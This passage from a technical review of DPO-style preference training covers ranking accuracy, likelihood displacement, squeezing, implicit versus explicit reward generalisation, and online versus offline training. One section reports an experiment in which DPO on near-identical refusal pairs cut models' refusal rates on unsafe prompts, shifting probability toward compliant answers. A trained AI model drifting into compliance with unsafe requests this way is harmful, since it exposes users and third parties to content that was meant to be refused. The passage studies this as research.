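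Chen and colleagues call the difference between actual and ideal accuracy the alignment gap. Some of the gap may come from the training data. The ideal accuracy is for a model trained on AlpacaFarm's own preferences, but the developers of many of these models have not documented which preferences they used. A model that learned its training preferences perfectly could still score badly if they differ from AlpacaFarm's.

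### Rankings inherited from the reference model

To rule out that problem, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The Pythia model's loss fell steadily. But when its loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

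The loss formula explains why. Let $c$ be the rejected answer's lead under the reference model, measured as a difference in log-probability. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if

$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the requirement becomes extreme as the lead grows:

| Rejected answer's initial lead | Loss at which the order reverses | Gradient weight at that point |
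|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can be almost impossible to correct. That is too strong when the rejected answer leads by only 5 in log-probability, because a modest fall in the loss removes that lead. Leads of 50 or more are a real obstacle, and length alone can produce them. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival starts 50 behind. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones. But length can't be the whole problem, because the released models were still close to chance after the correction for length.

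Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, attribute ranking errors to the way DPO weights training pairs. A pair's gradient weight depends on how much the policy has improved on the reference model, not on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly. A pair that the reference model ranks badly wrong therefore loses weight as soon as the policy does a little better, while a correctly ranked pair can keep a large weight it no longer needs. Their method modifies SimPO by replacing its fixed margin with one that varies by pair. The margin is zero for pairs above the batch average and grows for pairs below it.

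The tests used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when training began with SFT on a base model. RM-Bench tests whether a model can tell subtle differences in quality from differences in style.

| Method | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, better answer has worse style | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.7 | 54.6 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
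| SimPO | 78.1 | 56.9 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| AMaPO | 77.3 | 58.6 | 25.4 | 26.4 |

The DPO model ranked 91.6% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but got 85% wrong when the worse answer had the better style. It apparently learned to rank mostly by style, and the newer methods reduced this only a little. None of the four methods that Deng and colleagues compared on RM-Bench reached an average accuracy of 60% on any of their four models.

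The table gives some support to Deng and colleagues' view that better ranking leads to better answers, since DPO is last in every column. But SimPO's win rate is 4.4 points lower than AMaPO's, even though it ranks UltraFeedback pairs slightly better. The accuracy comparison may also favour the two newer methods, because Deng and colleagues treat a higher average probability per token as equivalent to a higher total probability, and the two aren't equivalent when answers differ in length.

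### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues saw win rate fall during a run while ranking accuracy kept rising. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because the loss on held-out data was still decreasing when the two measures began to diverge.

Chen and colleagues then varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor between 0, which removes it, and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was large. They suspect that a policy far from its reference model keeps improving its margins while losing the general writing ability it acquired in pretraining. Both experiments used Pythia 2.8B and judged win rate on 500 answers to training prompts, so how far a larger model can safely move from its reference model is an open question.

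When Deng and colleagues varied AMaPO's $\beta$, the two measures rose and fell together, with the best results near 3. At higher values the margins became sharper, but the chosen answers became less probable and the output got worse.

A theorem in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what a low DPO loss does guarantee. It concerns reward accuracy. Let $\Delta L$ be the difference between a model's average loss and the lowest average that any predictor of the labels could reach. Then

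$$\text{best possible reward accuracy} - \text{actual reward accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\,\Delta L}$$

An excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of at most 14 percentage points, and an excess loss of 0.0001 allows at most 1.4 points. If people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, some excess loss may remain no matter how large the network is. Wills and colleagues stress that high reward accuracy does not guarantee the right ranking or better output. The probabilities of both answers may even fall.

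### How a chosen answer loses probability

Take the pair from earlier, in which the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer with −45. Suppose that training lowers them to −55 and −54. The log-ratios are −5 and −9, so with $\beta$ = 0.1 the reward margin is

$$0.1 \times (-5) - 0.1 \times (-9) = 0.4$$

The margin, and therefore the loss, is the same as when the log-probabilities went to −48 and −47, but the chosen answer is now 148 times less likely than before training.

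In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a steep fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

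The probability of chosen answers can rise during training, and Razin and colleagues found pairs on which it did. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that a fall is unavoidable, because the expected log-ratio between the trained and reference models is tied to a KL divergence that forces it down. But that constraint applies to an average over everything the reference model writes. Chosen answers are only a selection of that output, so their probability can rise while that of other answers falls.

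A probability of $e^{-50}$ is so small that losing nearly all of it frees almost nothing for other answers. The fall matters because the probabilities of many similar answers usually fall too. Together these answers can hold a large share of the total probability, and whatever they lose goes to other answers.

### Pairs that are too similar

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation of why training can lower the chosen answer's probability. They blamed pairs that differ by only a few words. Suppose two solutions to a math problem differ by one digit. Up to that digit, the push up on the chosen text and the push down on the rejected text cancel. After it, both texts continue with the same words in nearly the same context, so pushing those words down in the rejected text also pushes them down in the chosen one. Pal and colleagues showed this in controlled settings and proposed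 DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer's probability drops below its level under the reference model.

Razin and colleagues agree that similarity is the cause but dispute that it should be measured by counting changed words. They tested the simplest case, one prompt with single-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt and averaged the results over ten such runs. The table shows the largest drop during training.

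| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

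The drop from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless, since the model's answer still agrees with the statement. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it output "Yes". Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, long answers or the initial SFT. Displacement doesn't require any of these, because it appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, and also in models that had not been through SFT.

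The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. It computes a hidden vector from the text so far and takes the inner product of that vector with a fixed vector for each token. The result is the token's logit, and higher logits become higher probabilities. For a preference pair, the gradient moves the hidden vector along $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, the difference between the two token vectors. Every other token's logit rises or falls depending on how its vector aligns with that difference.

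In this invented example, the vectors have two dimensions, and the first coordinate stands for negativity. Training takes one step of size 1 and changes only the hidden vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

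Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 1). This cancels the negative meaning they share, and because "Never" is the more negative of the two, the result points towards "Yes". In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the chosen and rejected answers, then

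$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement. They tested this by training three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score matched ranking them by displacement exactly for every model. Training on high-scoring groups lowered the probability of the chosen answers, while training on low-scoring groups raised it. Neither Pal and colleagues' edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted the outcome. However, the score partly measures length, because hidden vectors nearly always have positive inner products, so a pair with a long rejected answer tends to score high.

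In their most worrying experiment, they tried only to make models refuse unsafe prompts more often. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each prompt, marked refusals as better, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, with a similar drop on unseen ones. For Gemma 2B, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training therefore made one refusal less likely in favour of a similar one, and probability moved to answers that complied. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an imitation term also raised the rate, but by less. Human-labelled pairs with more varied answers from other models caused no displacement.

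### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the cause in the push on the rejected answer. Lowering one token's probability by gradient steps does not share the loss out evenly. If the step size on the scores is $\eta$, the rejected token's score changes by $-\eta(1-\pi_l)$, where $\pi_l$ is its probability, and every other token $i$ gains $\eta\pi_i$. The tokens that were already likely gain the most. With a step size of 1 and four tokens, the effect depends heavily on where the rejected token starts:

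| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 70% | 59.5% |
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 20% | 28.0% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 9% | 11.3% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 1% | 1.2% |

Training that lowers the probability of a likely rejected token raises the probability of every other token, but if the rejected token is already unlikely, only the most likely token gains and reasonable alternatives become less likely too. Ren and Sutherland call this second case the squeezing effect. They expect it to be worst when the answers come from people or other models, because the policy already assigns those answers a low probability.

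Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, and measured the probabilities of many texts that were not in the training data. During DPO, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. Probability shifted instead to the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger and faster rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers. Tokens that are each the most likely at their position don't necessarily form a good answer together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift is why models sometimes start repeating phrases after too much DPO.

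Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone cannot explain displacement. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden vector, the chosen answer never loses probability. The push up on the chosen token raises its score by $\eta$ and also changes every token's score by $-\eta\pi_i$, which exactly cancels the squeezing from the push down. Displacement therefore requires hidden vectors that change or answers longer than one token. In longer answers, the two pushes act after different opening words and no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training is more complicated than their one-token case, and consider the two analyses compatible.

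They describe compatible mechanisms but differ on which pairs cause the damage. Squeezing should be mild when the model wrote both answers, yet the damage was severe in the refusal experiment, where the model had written both.

### Remedies and what they test

If an unlikely rejected answer causes squeezing, making it more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. This improvement is good evidence that the rejected answer's starting probability matters.

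Several later methods weaken the push on the rejected answer instead. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes this push depend on the current probabilities of the two answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also process images, and traces squeezing to easy rejected answers whose gradient DPO does not shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the push down makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces direct optimisation on ambiguous pairs with small changes to the model, using each pair only to check whether a change raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

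Squeezing also occurs outside fixed datasets. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same framework to GRPO, which trains on newly written answers, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

The most common fix is to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron added an imitation term to DPO to do this. But Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a higher probability is not always better. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a margin loss, with six settings for each. They then compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a reward model to estimate the trained models' chance of winning. Neither a higher probability for the chosen answers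 nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers reliably improved that estimate. A curve with a peak fitted the relationship between the chosen answers' probability and the win estimate about a quarter better than a straight line did.

In these experiments, higher probabilities for the chosen answers were associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower ones with more varied output that suited unfamiliar prompts better. Some displacement may therefore be useful. The warning sign was that the model's ten most likely next tokens became less varied while the chosen answers also lost probability, because probability was then concentrating on other tokens.

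### What a correct margin leaves unexplained

These results cast some doubt on the claim that DPO works because it contains a reward function. In the refusal experiment, the loss fell throughout training while the model's behaviour got worse. An implicit reward that orders the training pairs correctly does not determine what the policy writes.

The next table compares two ways of reaching the same margin on the example pair, to check whether a loss that scores each answer separately is safer. It uses $\beta$ = 0.1 and a reference point of zero for KTO.

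| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | KTO loss | Binary classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50, −45 (start) | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.386 |
| −55, −54 (both fall) | 0.513 | 0.912 | 1.315 |
| −48, −47 (chosen rises) | 0.513 | 0.900 | 1.196 |

All three losses improve even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. The classifier loss clearly favours making the chosen answer more likely, but KTO's loss barely does, because its S-shaped curve so heavily rewards making the rejected answer less likely. A human-like value function therefore doesn't prevent displacement in this example. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO leads to displacement in practice. The divergence account doesn't rule it out either, since chosen and rejected answers can become easy to tell apart while both become less likely.

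The experiments best support the view that the data matter. Training on pairs of near-identical refusals made a model less safe, while training on pairs with a clear contrast, using the same loss and the same kind of prompt, did not. This result also complicates the idea that a model should learn from its own answers, because two samples from one model are often too alike.

Any improvement in sampled answers has to come from changes in the probability of text outside the training pairs. Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest how this may happen. Rephrased versions of the chosen answer lost probability more slowly than rephrased versions of the rejected one, although the model had trained on neither, so the preference had spread to similar text. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that text aligned with the difference between the two answers gains the most probability. In Geng and colleagues'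 experiment with section headings, that difference was one extra heading, and the model went on to write 81. When the two answers are "No" and "Never", the same process can raise the probability of "Yes".

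## Whether the implicit reward works on new data

If DPO succeeds because it learns a reward, that reward should also score answers outside the training data accurately. Researchers test this by scoring answers with a DPO-trained model and comparing the results with those of an explicit reward model, the separate scorer used in RLHF. The implicit reward is usually less accurate, especially when familiar content is worded in a new way, but it is still accurate enough for some uses.

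### Two ways to compute a reward

Researchers test the implicit reward by measuring its reward accuracy on new pairs, which is how often the preferred answer has the higher log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how altered inputs affect reward models, sets the reference probability of every answer to 1. The implicit reward then depends only on the policy's log-probability, so the test measures ranking accuracy instead of reward accuracy and tends to favour short answers.

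An explicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the output layer differs. Instead of scoring every possible next token, the explicit reward model applies a single list of weights, $u$, to the hidden vector $h$ after the last token:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

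The explicit reward depends on the model's summary of the whole answer, while the implicit reward adds up how much training has changed the probability of each token.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same pairs. They used three chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets: Anthropic's HH, UltraFeedback, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They tested each of the nine combinations of model and dataset on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages the nine results.

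| Reward | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 76.7 | 63.5 |
| Explicit | 76.6 | 66.3 |

On the other datasets, the explicit reward scored 1.0 to 4.9 points higher than the implicit reward in all nine combinations. But both dropped by at least ten points on average, so DPO doesn't explain most of the drop.

Lin and colleagues then changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but tested on new answers from Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The explicit reward did better in both tests.

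The implicit reward sometimes scored higher. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and the explicit reward scored 56.3%. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored higher, at 69.4% to 63.8%.

### Why a paraphrase can fool the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to the tokens themselves. They calculated how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that training changes only the output layer. For an explicit reward, the change is then approximately

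$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the same weight as in DPO's gradient. The reward rises if the new answer's hidden vector is closer in direction to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Hidden vectors tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should benefit too.

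For an implicit reward, every token $a$ in the new answer interacts with every token $b$ in the training pair. If $b$ comes from the chosen answer, the effect is the similarity of the two hidden vectors times a coefficient:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid b\text{'s context}) - \pi(b \mid a\text{'s context}) + \text{overlap}$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The overlap measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. If the tokens are identical, ρ is positive. If they differ but each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do, ρ is likely to be negative, so training on one synonym lowers the reward of the other. Tokens in the rejected answer have the opposite effects.

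An invented example shows the result. Suppose the chosen answer ends in "yes" and the rejected answer, which opens differently, ends in "no". Where the chosen answer has "yes", the model gives "yes" 50%, "certainly" 30% and a third word 20%. Where the rejected answer has "no", it gives "no" 50%, "nope" 30% and a third word 20%. Training raises the score of "yes" by 1 in its context and lowers the score of "no" by 1 in its own. With β = 1, the rewards are:

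| Final word | Probability before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 50% | 73% | +0.38 |
| no (rejected) | 50% | 27% | −0.62 |
| certainly | 30% | 16% | −0.62 |
| nope | 30% | 44% | +0.38 |

The training pair now has a margin of +1, but the paraphrased pair has a margin of −1, so the implicit reward ranks "nope" above "certainly". Training moved probability from "certainly" to its synonym "yes", and some of the probability that "no" lost went to its synonym "nope".

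If all four words had been possible answers in the same context, the probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" would have changed by the same factor, and their implicit rewards would have been equal. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token answers, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts.

An explicit reward can avoid the problem. Suppose the hidden vectors are (1, 0.2) after "yes" and (−1, 0.1) after "no". If the weights start at zero, one step of size 1 moves them to the first vector minus the second, (2, 0.1). An answer ending in "certainly", with a vector of (0.9, 0.3), then scores 1.83, and one ending in "nope", with a vector of (−0.8, 0.2), scores −1.58. This works only if synonyms already have similar hidden vectors in the base model.

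### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested the theory on prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". They trained four small models on 80 prompts to prefer agreement. Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing. This matches the reversal in the invented example.

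This experiment used only eight answers and 50 passes through the data, which made it easy for the models to rely on particular words. A more realistic experiment used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish, and other tests covered mathematics and code.

| Test after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit | Implicit |
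|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| In French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| In Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit reward led by nearly 11 points on both the original and the paraphrased pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that new pairs from the same dataset already resemble paraphrases, since their content is similar to the training data's but their wording differs. Lin and colleagues had found no gap within a dataset, but their smallest dataset had 22,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues found that the explicit reward's advantage grows when data are scarce, so dataset size may explain the difference.

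On code and one of the mathematics tests, the implicit reward was well ahead of the explicit reward. The token-cue theory predicts only that the explicit reward should lose its advantage on unfamiliar subjects, so it does not explain a lead of 22 points for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues leave this lead unexplained.

After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, both rewards scored 97% on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. The implicit reward had scored 73.7% on the same test after training on general chat, so it apparently learned something about how RewardMATH's answers were written that did not apply to RewardBench's.

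### Explanations that failed

Other researchers had suggested that the implicit reward performs poorly because a DPO model has to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing a correct proof, for example, is often harder than checking one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to check answers without learning to write them. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If δ equals β, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would still do so fewer than three times in a billion.

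The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but no efficient general method for finding them is known. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, and the explicit reward did so with 98.0%. The implicit model never produced a valid route when the researchers had it generate one for each network.

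The result concerns accuracy in judging responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing them might still explain why a policy trained with DPO differs from one trained with RLHF.

They also tested two technical explanations on Llama 3.1 8B. An explicit reward that averaged the hidden vectors of all tokens, instead of using only the last one, still did better on paraphrases than the implicit reward. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not eliminate the difference either.

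A third kind of reward model reads an answer, is prompted to say whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. On reworded and translated answers, it scored 66.6%, about the same as the explicit reward's 66.5% and well above the implicit reward's 60.2%. This model also relies on token probabilities, so the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of the answer's own words.

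### Tests from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can match an answer's style to a user's request. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in features such as formality and length, then four prompts that each suited one of the answers. The explicit reward model from the open Tulu 3 family picked the better-suited answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO model built on the same base model did so in 55.4%. They picked the best of all four answers 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The two models may have been trained on different data, so their different output layers may not explain the whole gap.

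In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on mathematics when the answers resembled those used in training. They trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions from a policy, then used them to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from the same policy. They also tested how well the rewards identified the faulty step in solutions with a different format, using F1, a score that balances missed errors against false alarms.

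| Base model | Picking solutions: explicit | Implicit (DPO) | Finding errors: explicit | Implicit (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 38.2 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 37.7 | 31.9 |

The second test changed the task as well as the format. Gao and colleagues point out that DPO training constrains only the total reward of a finished answer. Two steps with rewards of 0.5 each have the same total as two steps with rewards of 3 and −2, although only the second pair marks a step as bad. They kept the log-ratio but trained it on every partial solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. This raised the error-finding scores to between 34.0 and 45.6, ahead of the explicit reward on all four models. The log-ratio can therefore support a good reward if it is trained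 with a suitable loss.

### Choosing and labelling training pairs

Developers also use the implicit reward to produce or select training data, since any DPO model supplies one without extra training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) treats it as a way to estimate preferences without new labels or a separately trained reward model.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the implicit reward to let models label their own answers. A DPO-trained model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards became a new preference pair for another round of DPO. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. With more DPO on the original pairs instead, the two models reached at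 most 13.4% and 22.5%.

These gains depended on correcting the reward for length. Without the correction, the winning answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, and training Zephyr for one round on those labels alone raised its score only to 13.3%. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward raised the score to 18.9%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.4%. Chen, Liu and colleagues also mixed in some of the original pairs to keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes, but they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

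They report a result that seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. An implicit reward may work best on text that its own model wrote. But the pairs came from a dataset built partly by using the implicit reward to select its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It therefore scored the two answers in each pair unusually far apart, an advantage the other two models did not have.

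In Lin and colleagues' own labelling experiment, the explicit reward did better. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a win rate of 10.1% after DPO. Two more rounds raised the win rate to 11.1% with implicit labels and 13.9% with explicit ones. On other datasets, the implicit reward was 62.0% accurate and the explicit reward 65.6%, so a modest difference in accuracy went with a much larger difference in improvement. Their procedure had no length penalty, which may have held back the implicit labels.

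None of these studies establishes a minimum accuracy for labelling. If errors were random, the formula Nishimori and colleagues derived for S-shaped losses would apply, and labels that are 70% accurate would keep 40% of the signal of perfect ones (1 − 2 × 0.3). But accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a model learns a consistent error as readily as a real preference. In Zephyr's results, a consistent bias towards long answers nearly eliminated the benefit.

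Choosing which existing pairs to train on asks less of the reward, because the labels are already there. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins, as measured by a separate DPO model. They expected these pairs to teach the most, since DPO gives more weight to pairs that a model cannot yet separate. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and measured length-corrected win rates:

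| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs matched or beat the full dataset, but a random tenth of the data came close, so the smaller set worked mostly because the full dataset was redundant. Selecting pairs by implicit reward added about one point over random selection. Qi and colleagues also prioritized pairs with negative margins, some of which are probably mislabeled, and this may have limited the gain.

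### Judging answers and writing them

The implicit reward predicts preferences on new pairs better than chance in most of these tests, so DPO learns more than the order of its training pairs. This supports Rafailov and colleagues' description of a DPO model as a reward model, but it is weaker evidence that the quality of this reward explains why DPO models write well.

A policy can be strong even when its implicit reward is weak, because writing a good answer takes only one good wording, while judging answers requires recognising a good one in any wording. In the invented example, training made "yes" more likely at the expense of "certainly". The model then misjudges the paraphrased pair, but its writing suffers little, since a user who wanted agreement still gets it. Training harms the writing when it moves probability to words with the opposite meaning, as in the experiment with "No" and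 "Never".

A better reward does not guarantee a better policy either. In the 2023 film review experiment, PPO used the true reward and still did worse than DPO. When Gao and colleagues added their DPO reward to reinforcement learning that already checked final answers, average scores rose for two of the four models and fell for the other two. Their improved reward raised the average for all four, so accuracy does matter when another training process relies on the reward. For DPO itself, we still lack a study of many trained models that compares how well each model's implicit reward judges its own new answers with how often people prefer its answers.

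## Why newly sampled answers improve training

A policy can get better at ranking a fixed set of answers without getting better at writing its own. Online training uses answers the policy has just written. The policy answers a batch of prompts, a reward model or another judge ranks the answers, and the best and worst become new preference pairs. After training on these pairs, the policy writes another batch. The loss can be the same as in offline training, but the results are usually better, so the loss alone can't explain how well preference training works.

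### A gap with the loss held constant

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the IPO loss on four public datasets. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judges and relabelled all the pairs with it. The offline policies trained on these pairs, while the online policies trained on their own new answers, ranked by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same pairs. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The setup favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and kept the best, but used only one setting for online training.

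Those policies had 770 million parameters, but newer and larger models show the gap too. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.1% after training on a fixed set of answers and 25.0% after training on newly sampled ones. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the figures were 56.6% and 66.5%.

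The gap is puzzling because online training adds no human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. Like Shi and colleagues, they prove that the two approaches should give the same policy under ideal conditions.

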